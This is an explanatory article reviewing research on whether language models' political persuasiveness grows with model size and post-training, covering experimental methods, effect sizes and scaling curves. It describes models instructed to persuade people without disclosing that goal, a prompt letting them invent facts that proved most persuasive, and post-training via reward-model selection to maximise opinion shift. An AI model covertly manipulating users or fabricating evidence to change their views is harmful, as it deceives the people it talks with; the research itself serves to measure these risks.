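# Whether AI persuasiveness grows with model scale and post-training

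## How is a model's persuasiveness measured?

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shift people's political opinions through written arguments and conversations. Some models are more persuasive than others, and researchers have run large experiments to find out why. One possible explanation is size, since larger models do better at most things. Another is post-training, the training a model gets after its first phase, which can make the same model more or less persuasive.

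Who benefits from AI persuasion depends on whether persuasiveness comes mainly from model size or from post-training. If it rises steeply with size, the advantage goes to whoever controls the largest models, which few organisations can afford to build. If cheap post-training accounts for most of it, a small model that runs on a laptop may persuade nearly as well, and any campaign or foreign propaganda office can have one. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) opens with both concerns. A third possibility is that post-training works very well but only a few companies know how to do it, which would also keep the advantage concentrated.

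### The standard experiment

The *Science* paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and several universities, describes a typical experiment of this kind. The team recruited British adults through the paid-survey website Prolific. Each participant first wrote a few sentences on an unrelated question, which screened out people who typed nonsense. A computer then picked a political issue at random, such as whether the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. They also explained their view in their own words.

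The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups. Most participants talked with a model that had been instructed to persuade them of a particular stance without mentioning that goal. The conversations had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Other participants read a static message of about 200 words instead. Most of the control group also chatted with a model, but about dogs, paper books, or working from home. Everyone then answered the same three questions again, and the researchers explained what the study had been about.

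Studies need a control group because people's answers often change even when no model has argued with them. Writing out their reasons, for example, can shift their opinions slightly. A control chat about dogs takes similar time and also involves typing to a chatbot, so the main difference is the lack of persuasion. With thousands of participants, random assignment makes the groups nearly alike in age, party and willingness to change their minds. Researchers can also compare models by randomly assigning people to them, so that a difference in final opinions comes from the models rather than from the people who used them.

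The persuasive effect is the average opinion after treatment among people a model tried to persuade, minus the average opinion at the same point in the control group. Researchers use the answers people gave before treatment only to adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

Even with random assignment, results can be biased if people quit partway. In the *Science* paper's studies, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses using these participants' original opinions as their final ones, and the key results held.

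### Percentage points, percentages and odds

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three groups of 1,000 people give their opinion of free bus travel on a 0–100 scale.

| Group (invented) | Average before | Average after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, chats about dogs | 50 | 51 | – |
| Talks with model A | 50 | 57 | 57 − 51 = 6 pp |
| Talks with model B | 50 | 60 | 60 − 51 = 9 pp |

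Persuasive effects are measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one step on the 0–100 scale. Scores in Model A's audience rose by 7 points, but scores in the control group rose by 1 without any persuasion, so Model A's effect is 6 pp.

A difference in persuasiveness can be stated in percentage points (pp) or as a relative percentage, and the two can leave very different impressions. If model A moves people by 6 pp and model B by 9 pp, model B is 3 pp, or 50%, more persuasive. A model that moved people by 1.5 pp where another managed 1 pp would also be 50% more persuasive, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. The relative percentage therefore means little without its baseline. For example, the *Science* paper's abstract reports that prompting (the instructions a model gets) boosted persuasiveness by as much as 27%, which was a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 pp.

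If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (also an invented figure) and each group has 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval around the 3 pp difference between B and A runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 pp. If adjusting for opening opinions cuts the remaining standard deviation to 15 points, the interval narrows to roughly 1.7 to 4.3 pp. Differences between models are often smaller than 3 pp, so these studies need many people. The three studies in the *Science* paper had 76,977 participants in total (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once).

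An average also doesn't show how the shift is distributed across people. An average of six points could mean that everyone shifted by 6, or that one person in five shifted by 30 and the rest didn't change. The average also includes people who agreed from the start, who have less room to shift.

Results are even harder to compare when the outcome is a yes or a no, because 1 pp then means one person in a hundred, and no fixed rate converts scale points into people. If everyone starts at 45 on the scale, a 9-point increase moves them to 54 and could change every "no" to a "yes". If everyone starts at 30, the same increase might not change any answers.

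Some studies report yes-or-no results as odds ratios, which are also easy to misread. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 50% of the control group would vote for free buses, and 60% of model B's audience would. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5, or "50% higher odds". But the effect is 10 pp, which means only 20% more people say yes. If just 5% of the control group had said yes, the same odds ratio would raise the share to about 7.3%, a gain of 2.3 pp.

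*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. It reported an odds ratio of 0.58 for being persuaded by an AI afterwards, which means 42% lower odds. The equivalent drop in percentage points depends on how many people would be persuaded without the lesson. If half of the people who hadn't taken the lesson were persuaded, the ratio would mean about 37% of those who had taken it were, a drop of 13 percentage points. If only a tenth were persuaded without it, the ratio would mean about 6% were persuaded with it, a drop of 4 points.

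The same result can look very different depending on how it is expressed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), describes a propaganda experiment in which 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read an article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. That is an increase of 19 percentage points, a relative increase of 78%, or an odds ratio of about 2.4.

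To pool studies, reviewers first have to convert the results to a common scale. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders using five-point scales, a 101-point scale and yes-or-no answers. It used a standardized effect, which for a scale is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of the answers, with a correction for small samples. Before that correction, Model A's 6 pp effect with a spread of 25 points becomes 0.24. The result depends on how much opinions vary within a group, so the same 6 pp would become 0.3 if the spread were only 20 points.

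### Scale, post-training and scaling laws

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A small model has perhaps half a billion parameters, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Compute is the amount of arithmetic the training takes, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Model scale can refer to either parameters or compute. The *Science* paper measures it by pretraining compute, under the name "effective compute", and its largest model used more than 10,000 times as much as its smallest.

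A freshly pretrained model only continues text. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions appear on the internet. Post-training is all the training after that point, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant or fits it to a particular job. Companies post-train their own models extensively and mostly in secret, which makes it difficult to test the effect of scale fairly. If one company's big model persuades better than another company's small one, the cause could be size or post-training. To address this, Hackenburg and colleagues took open models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, and trained them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations to produce the chat-tuned models.

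Post-training can also aim at persuasion directly, and two methods come up repeatedly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows a model chosen examples and trains it to imitate them. Here the examples were about 9,000 conversations that had shifted people's opinions more than expected. The other method uses a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. The team trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the persuading model then drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The persuading model's own parameters stay as they were, so calling this "training" stretches the word a little. (Developers often use reward models differently, adjusting the main model until its replies score well.)

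The expectation that persuasiveness changes predictably with model size comes mostly from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or compute. It is fitted to existing models and used to predict the performance of larger ones. In the best-known examples, a model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow. Many abilities have improved as this error has fallen. If persuasiveness followed a similar curve, one could measure today's models and predict how persuasive a model with ten or a hundred times the compute would be.

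For persuasion the usual candidate is a log-linear relationship:

persuasive effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, *b*. If *b* were 1, for example, ten times the compute would add 1 point, a hundred times would add 2 and a thousand times would add 3. People who expect compute to keep multiplying may see this as steady growth, while people paying for the compute may see that each extra point costs ten times as much as the last. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) took the second view of their results for static messages, describing "sharply diminishing returns".

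There were reasons from the start to doubt that persuasiveness would keep growing with model scale. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for changing anyone's opinion. People may also have a limit to how far they will move in nine minutes, however good the argument. And measured persuasion can't keep rising in a straight line on an opinion scale that stops at 100.

### Ratings, simulated audiences and willingness

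Thousands of paid conversations are expensive, so many studies of persuasiveness measure something cheaper. The cheapest option that still involves people is to show them a text and ask how convincing it is. Noels and colleagues class such ratings as proxies, because a reader can find a message very persuasive without changing their view. A committed supporter may call an argument for their own side excellent while their agreement stays at 95, and an opponent may find the same argument irritating but still move from 10 to 15. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings may overstate real persuasion, partly because people give socially desirable answers.

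Other researchers use a second language model as the audience instead of people. This is fast and allows tests that would be unethical to run on humans, but simulated participants are poor substitutes for real ones. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated participants with matched real ones. The simulated opinion changes were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones only when the models started from realistic opinions. Even then, the simulated participants changed their minds more often and in smaller steps, and they failed to predict which comments humans found most convincing. Simulations can also show effects not found in people. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), LLMs gave statistically significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in human samples, depending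 on the model. In one case in the survey by Noels and colleagues, tests on simulated users predicted that personalized chatbots would make people behave more sustainably, but real people showed no such change.

Automated tests also rank the same models differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran fifteen models through nine published tests that use software in place of a human audience. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Seven different models ranked first on at least one of the nine tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Whether larger models appear more persuasive could therefore depend on which test is used.

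Part of that disagreement comes from refusals, which depend on whether a model is willing to persuade at all. Some tests measure this willingness on purpose. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for positions as harmful as terrorism and counted how often they tried. On the clearly harmful topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. These counts are useful, especially because nobody can ethically test whether such arguments work on real people, but they don't measure how convincing the arguments are.

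A model's willingness to persuade can affect scores meant to measure its ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as zero persuasion, and found that models which refuse some tasks but not others lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Experiments with human participants have the same problem. If model B from the invented example refused to argue in one conversation out of five, and those conversations changed nobody's mind, its measured effect would fall from 9 to 7.2 pp, even though its arguments were as good as before.

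## Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

An early study, Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), compared five of the company's own Claude models. Anthropic classed two as compact, meaning smaller, faster and cheaper (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku), and three as frontier, meaning larger and more capable (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). The researchers picked 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. The models then wrote arguments of about 250 words for each of the 56 claims, using four different prompts. One prompt, for example, asked for logical reasoning, and another let the model invent facts and sources.

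In the study, 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again. A model's score was the average change in rating. Within each class of models, every newer model scored higher than the one before it. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, and its arguments didn't differ significantly from those of human writers. Most participants' ratings stayed the same or changed by one point. The most persuasive prompt overall was the one that allowed models to make things up.

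Anthropic called this a "scaling trend", but the models are ordered by generation rather than size. Generations can also differ in training data and post-training, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the models' sizes. Comparing Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 3 Opus comes closer to a test of size, because they belong to the same generation, and the larger model, Opus, scored higher. But that is only one pair, and Anthropic may have post-trained the two differently.

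The study also had no control group that rated the same claims without reading an argument. Its control readers saw arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. This suggests that people weren't answering at random, but it doesn't show how far opinions on space ethics drift when people are asked twice. Anthropic also acknowledged that some readers may have reported a change because they thought they were supposed to. Such shifts would raise every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the effects.

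### A message from each of 24 models

A fair test of size needs many models that differ in size and little else. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 24 such models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, published in *PNAS*. They had reported a "log scaling law" in the 2024 preprint of the same paper.

Of the 24 models, 22 were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They came from five families: Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with a similar design and training text. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best commercial models at the time.

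The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of each open model on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, after removing refusals. They didn't train any model to persuade. Beforehand, they ran a pilot with 2,325 participants to see whether the choice of examples mattered. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters separately on three public datasets and compared the results with the version post-trained by Meta, its developer. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

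GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus kept their developers' post-training because outsiders can't remove it. The comparison is therefore fair among the open models, but at the top of the range it can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy positions, for a total of 720. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, privatizing more of veterans' healthcare, and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The team chose them from an earlier study in which people had been persuadable and average opinions weren't near either end of the scale.

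The study ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 US adults. About one in five read nothing and served as the control group, one in twenty read a message by a human, and the rest read a single AI message. Everyone answered four questions about the policy on a 0–100 scale. The researchers adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge because they hadn't asked for opinions beforehand.

A model of average size had a persuasive effect of 5.77 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). The smallest model, Pythia-70M, often wrote incoherent, off-topic text, and readers were much more likely to identify its messages as AI-written. Two mid-sized models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, persuaded about as well as the two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo. The commercial models were among the most persuasive, with Claude 3 Opus slightly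 ahead. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which the earlier study had found to be effective.

### What a tenfold increase adds

The team's main analysis, which they had committed to in advance, fitted a log-linear curve:

persuasive effect = *a* + *b* × ln(size ÷ average size)

Here *a* is 5.77 pp, the effect of the average model. The slope *b* is 1.26 pp, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.87. The paper uses natural logarithms, so *b* is the gain from making a model about 2.7 times as large. A tenfold increase is about 2.3 of those steps, so the gain is 1.26 × 2.3 = 2.9 pp, with an interval from about 1.5 to 4.3.

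The gain is the same wherever the increase starts, but the cost isn't:

- Going from 0.7 to 7 billion parameters takes 6.3 billion more parameters and adds 2.9 pp, or 0.46 pp per extra billion.
- Going from 30 to 300 billion takes 270 billion more and also adds 2.9 pp, or about 0.01 pp per extra billion.

The curve is more reliable for differences like these than for the effect at a particular size. The paper gives the average size as 37.9 billion parameters, which is the arithmetic mean of the 24 sizes. Averaging the logarithms, the usual way to centre a curve like this, gives about 6 billion. The choice of average shifts the whole curve up or down but does not change its slope.

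The curve rises by about 10.5 pp (5.4 to 15.6) across the full range, from 70 million parameters to the 300 billion the team assumed for the two commercial models. It rises by 4.7 pp (2.4 to 7.0) between 7 billion and 300 billion. Neither increase is trivial when the average effect is under 6 pp. The 2024 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless described the best models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The published abstract says "only slightly", but even that is hard to infer from the log-linear curve alone.

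Comparing models directly gives better support. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, although the curve would put it nearly 5 pp ahead. But the experiment didn't measure any one small model very precisely. The researchers divided the people who read AI messages equally among four size groups, and the group of smallest models had fourteen members while the group of largest had two. As a result, about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B and 2,400 read messages from Claude 3 Opus. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier invented example, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 3 pp, so a real gap of 2 pp could easily go undetected. Qwen1.5-7B is also one of four models with about 7 billion parameters, so its good result may be partly luck.

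After allowing for model, issue and size, the effects of individual messages still had a standard deviation of 3.4 pp, more than the gain from a tenfold increase in size. The gain from size also differed between issues. Ten times the parameters would add about 0.9 pp on an issue where the gain is one standard deviation below average, and about 4.9 pp on an issue where it is one standard deviation above. In the preprint, messages on affirmative action had small effects that grew little with size, while messages on veterans' healthcare had larger effects that grew faster. Size may raise persuasiveness by a similar proportion on every issue, and people may be easier to persuade on some issues than others.

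Persuasiveness still rose with model size when the team compared models within families, dropped Pythia-70M, or assumed that the commercial models had at least a trillion parameters. Adding bends to the log-linear curve didn't significantly improve its fit. The number of parameters predicted persuasiveness much better than the amount of pretraining text, another possible measure of scale.

### Where different curves lead

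A log-linear curve has no ceiling. To see whether the data suggested one, Hackenburg and colleagues compared five kinds of curve, this time fitted to individual participants' answers. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

The table shows how well each curve fits. AIC and BIC are standard scores that reward a close fit and penalize complicated formulas, BIC more heavily in this case. Lower scores are better, and the table gives how far each curve scores above the lowest. For the last column, the team predicted each language model's result from the results of the others.

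| Curve | As size keeps growing | AIC above best | BIC above best | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | levels off | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | levels off | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | same gain per tenfold increase | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | larger gain with each tenfold increase | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | levels off | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

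The log-logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens towards a maximum, fits best overall. If it holds for larger models, one with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 pp more persuasive. A power law predicts that future models would be as much as 5 pp more persuasive. Extending the slope from the main analysis predicts gains of 2.9 pp at 3 trillion and 5.8 pp at 30 trillion.

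So the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, and the evidence for one curve over another is modest. The log-logistic curve fits clearly better than the log-linear one by AIC, but its lead by BIC is only 1.5, and their prediction errors are nearly equal. The evidence for flattening at the top also depends on two commercial models of unknown size. If they have more than 300 billion parameters, the flattening is sharper, because it took more parameters to reach the same persuasiveness. When the team repeated the analysis with 1.7 trillion, a figure from unconfirmed reports, the lead of the two S-shaped curves grew, with AIC differences of 15 to 25. But if developer post-training made these two models less persuasive, the curve would flatten even if size still helped.

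### Coherence and staying on topic

An explanation would make a ceiling on persuasiveness more believable, so the researchers looked for one in the messages. They measured length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and the share of moral and emotional words. They also gave each message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for using mostly correct English, addressing the assigned issue, and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgments. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the full set.

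Task completion was the only one of these features that significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models also completed the task more reliably. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, in effect comparing models that were equally good at it, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

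Larger models may be more persuasive on average because they make fewer basic mistakes. Very small models often write nonsense or argue for the wrong side, which gives readers no case for the intended position. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores for avoiding these mistakes, so a larger model couldn't improve in this respect.

The preprint largely accepted this explanation. It said that size appeared to increase persuasiveness "only to the extent" that it improved task completion, and it referred to "an imminent ceiling". The *PNAS* version calls task completion a "potential mediator", meaning a possible step between size and persuasion, and urges caution about the inference. A summary by Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, omits that caution. It says the best models' edge "wasn't due to some rhetorical magic", just a greater chance of producing a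 legible message on the right subject.

### Is there a ceiling?

The task-completion result implies a ceiling only if task completion is the main way in which size helps, and the experiment can't establish that. Researchers randomly assigned people to messages, so they know that the messages caused the changes in opinion, but they didn't randomly assign task-completion scores to models. A model that writes clean, relevant English probably also knows more about Medicaid, anticipates more objections and picks better examples. If those abilities improve together as models grow, adjusting for one can remove the apparent effect of the others. With only 24 models, these effects are difficult to separate.

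The score is also too coarse to reveal differences between good arguments. A dull paragraph on veterans' healthcare and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3 if they're legible, relevant and argue for the assigned side. A model that already scores 3 could therefore become more persuasive without its score changing. A better test would compare models of different sizes using only messages that scored 3. Researchers could also correct the small models' mistakes, show some people the originals and others the corrected versions, and see how much of the persuasiveness gap between small and large models disappears.

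The comparison with human messages gives some independent support for a limit. Those messages had already persuaded readers in an earlier experiment, and no model significantly outdid them. Perhaps 200 words can only move a reader so far on a familiar political issue, which would explain why quite different writers get similar results. But the comparison used only ten human messages, one for each issue, and a model could match a good human message without reaching the limit of what a message can do.

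Short messages may also not show everything larger models are better at. A short message can't answer a reader's objection or find out why the reader disagrees, and all the models in the experiment wrote messages of about the same length. Hackenburg and colleagues say larger models plausibly have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text doesn't bring out. Their later *Science* experiments tested scale in conversation, where a model can use such abilities.

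The team also did not try to make any of the models as persuasive as possible. The prompts were two or three sentences long and simply asked for a persuasive argument, and the fine-tuning trained the models to follow instructions in general. The paper puts the ceiling in its own setting at about 12 pp and says that models trained to persuade could exceed it. Such training might improve small and large models by the same amount, which would raise the ceiling without changing the effect of size, or it might help large models more. This experiment provides no evidence either way.

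The paper discusses two further limitations. First, OpenAI and Anthropic might have post-trained their models to be less persuasive, which would make size look less useful than it is. The paper considers this unlikely, because weakening persuasion could also damage creative writing and argument. A worried company would more likely train its model to refuse political requests, but both models complied with every request. Second, the participants were more liberal, more Democratic and more female than the US population. If such people are easier to persuade, the measured effects are probably too high for all the models, but that wouldn't necessarily change the shape of the curve.

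According to the paper, the results should hold for emails, social media posts, pamphlets and other short texts written by models that have not been trained for persuasion and have no information about the reader. The experiment covers only models available by spring 2024, and only two of them were at the frontier. Within these limits, there is good evidence that larger models write more persuasive messages and that each extra percentage point takes far more parameters than the last. There is weaker evidence that the gains are about to stop.

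With 10,000 public training examples, an open model of 7 billion parameters could write political messages about as persuasive as those of the best commercial systems of early 2024. This finding holds whether or not persuasiveness has a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that building or obtaining a persuasive model may be cheaper and simpler than people had assumed, which could let a wider range of groups run influence campaigns.

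## Do larger models persuade more in conversation?

Larger models may have persuasive abilities that a 200-word message doesn't bring out. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the *Science* paper introduced earlier, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that larger models are more persuasive in conversation. Among open models with the same post-training, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.8 percentage points (pp) to the persuasive effect.

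### Three studies, 19 models and 707 issues

The research consists of three studies of UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. In Study 1, participants discussed one of ten political issues with one of 13 models. Ten of these were chat-tuned models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 3. Most participants then had a second conversation, always with OpenAI's GPT-4o, on an issue from a wider range. The researchers used these second conversations for persuasion post-training. Study 2 tested that post-training on a small and a large Llama model and on three OpenAI models. Study 3 compared four commercial models: two versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and xAI's Grok-3.

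The first ten issues came from YouGov polls, and the researchers excluded any where average opinion was already near one end of the scale. Four of the positions leaned Labour (such as ending a tax break for private schools), four leaned Conservative (such as letting police use live facial recognition), and two were neutral. The other 697 came partly from YouGov's list of topics and partly from GPT-4o, which drafted positions on subjects like hospital waiting times and prison reform. Hackenburg and colleagues call the full set politically balanced, though about half of the 697 lean Labour and less than a third lean Conservative. Issues were assigned at random, so this tilt shouldn't favour larger or smaller models.

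In each conversation, the model also received one of eight persuasion strategies at random, and half the time it received information about the participant. Each model's results average over these conditions, so they reflect typical rather than best performance.

Hackenburg and colleagues' total of 76,977 participants is the sum of three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), so it includes some people more than once. It also differs from the number of conversations, since most people in Study 1 had two. People who returned for a later study already knew that the chatbots were meant to persuade them, which may have made them harder to persuade. This shouldn't bias the results on scale, because that analysis compares models within the same study.

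The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues has the same results on scale as the *Science* paper, but its abstract is more dismissive. The team presented the findings as "contrary to popular concerns" and said that persuasive power would probably come more from post-training and prompting than from personalization or scale. In the *Science* abstract, they dropped the remark about popular concerns and added that personalization and scale "had smaller effects", which makes it clearer that scale had an effect. They also added several baselines to the main text, so readers can see the starting point for each percentage increase.

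### Conversations and static messages

Two of the studies included a static message, so the team could compare both formats using the same model.

| Model | Effect of static message (pp) | Extra effect of conversation (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Study 1) | 6.1 | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 3) | 6.9 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |

Conversation was 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report 41% for GPT-4o, but dividing 2.94 by 6.1 gives 48%. They say their result contrasts sharply with those of recent, smaller studies.

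The comparison doesn't show why conversation works better. In conversation, the model can respond to the person, but it also writes much more. On average, it sent about eight messages over nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. A long article by the same model might reduce the gap. The models also used the persuasion strategies only in conversation, but averaged over all eight, these added only about 0.3 pp compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive, too little to explain the gap.

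These effects are also measured per participant. Participants could stop early and still get paid, but most kept going, so they probably found the conversations interesting. Outside a paid study, it may be much easier to get someone to read 200 words than to get them to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. By the table's figures, a conversation shifts opinion more in total only if it reaches at least two-thirds as many people as the static message.

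### How to calculate effective compute

The study of single messages measured scale mainly by the number of parameters. The conversation studies use effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining (floating-point operations, or FLOPs). For models with public figures, the calculation is:

effective compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so its effective compute is:

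6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Ranking models by compute can give a different order from ranking them by parameters. Qwen1.5-14B has nearly twice as many parameters as Llama3-8B, but Alibaba trained it on only 4 trillion tokens, so its training used less than half as much compute.

The figures for most commercial models are rough estimates. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4o or how much text it trained on, so Hackenburg and colleagues use an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the research organisation Epoch AI. However, a table in their supplement lists a figure about four times as high. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied an estimate for the older GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested that ratio.

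### The three slopes

The researchers estimated each model's persuasive effect by comparing it with the control group in the same study. They fitted a straight line to these effects against the logarithm of compute, allowing the general level of persuasion to differ between studies. They had committed in advance to fitting one line to all the models, and later fitted separate lines to the two groups. This analysis covers 17 models and excludes conversations that used persuasion post-training.

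| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| 10 chat-tuned | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| 7 developer post-trained | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The chat-tuned models provide the cleanest test of scale. They all had the same post-training, on conversations from which the researchers had removed refusals and phrases such as "As an AI language model". Their compute is known, and the largest used about 5,000 times as much as the smallest. Secret post-training and wrong guesses about size therefore can't distort the slope. These are the results from Study 1:

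| Chat-tuned model | Effective compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.68 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.07 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.44 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 720 | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama3-70B | 6,300 | 7.95 |
| Llama3-405B | 36,450 | 8.70 |

The smallest model hardly moved anyone, while the largest was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.43 percentage points in the same study. More than 10% of the people assigned to the smallest model quit before the final questions, compared with 3% of the control group. The smallest model's score could be too high if the people it annoyed most were the ones who quit. But when the researchers assumed that everyone who quit had kept their original opinion, the slope was still 1.83. Weighting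 the participants to match the UK population by age, sex and education also made little difference.

The persuasive effect may not grow by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. It rises by about 3.1 pp per tenfold increase from the smallest model to Qwen1.5-7B, but by only about 1.4 pp from there to Llama3-405B. A flexible curve predicted the results for chat-tuned models slightly better than a straight line, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, so the team kept the line.

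Compute may not be the best measure of scale. Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B were trained with nearly the same amount of compute, but the Qwen model has four times as many parameters and was 2.1 percentage points more persuasive. More training text may also help. Llama3-70B was 1.7 points more persuasive than Qwen1.5-72B, which has almost the same number of parameters but used about a fifth of the compute because it was trained on less text. Both gaps have a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, and the two model families also differ in other ways.

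The slope for the developer post-trained models can't isolate the effect of scale, because differences in post-training are large enough to hide it. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen1.5-72B had an effect of 8.68 pp, compared with 6.26 pp for the version chat-tuned for the study. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by more than 3 pp.

There are also only seven of these models, and they cover a narrower range of compute. Within any one study, the largest used between 12 and 81 times as much compute as the smallest. The interval is therefore wide. It includes zero but also barely includes the chat-tuned slope of 1.83, so these results don't show that scale stops helping commercial models. The team found that the developer slope was significantly lower than the chat-tuned one, by 1.39 pp (0.11 to 2.72), but differences in post-training could explain that even if size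 helps both groups equally.

### Checking the slope with two Llama models

Llama3-8B and Llama3-405B are useful for checking the slope because they come from the same family and differ mainly in size. Meta trained both on 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model has 405 ÷ 8 = 50.6 times as many parameters and used 50.6 times as much compute. The logarithm of 50.6 is 1.70, which means that the two models are 1.70 tenfold steps apart. The chat-tuned slope predicts a gap of:

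1.83 × 1.70 = 3.1 pp (2.4 to 3.8)

In Study 1, the observed gap was 8.70 − 5.24 = 3.5 pp. Study 2 retested the pair (under the name Llama 3.1) on the wider set of issues, and the gap was 7.64 − 5.93 = 1.7 pp. Each gap has a margin of error of about 1 pp. The prediction is close to the first result and too high for the second. This comparison isn't an independent test of the prediction, because the researchers used results from both studies to estimate the slope.

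The scale analysis uses a higher figure for the large model in Study 2, 8.10 pp, which makes the gap 2.2 pp. That figure includes about 2,800 extra conversations in which the model was told either to rely on facts or to make them up. The small model had no such conversations, so the 1.7 pp gap is the fairer comparison.

### Two headlines from the same data

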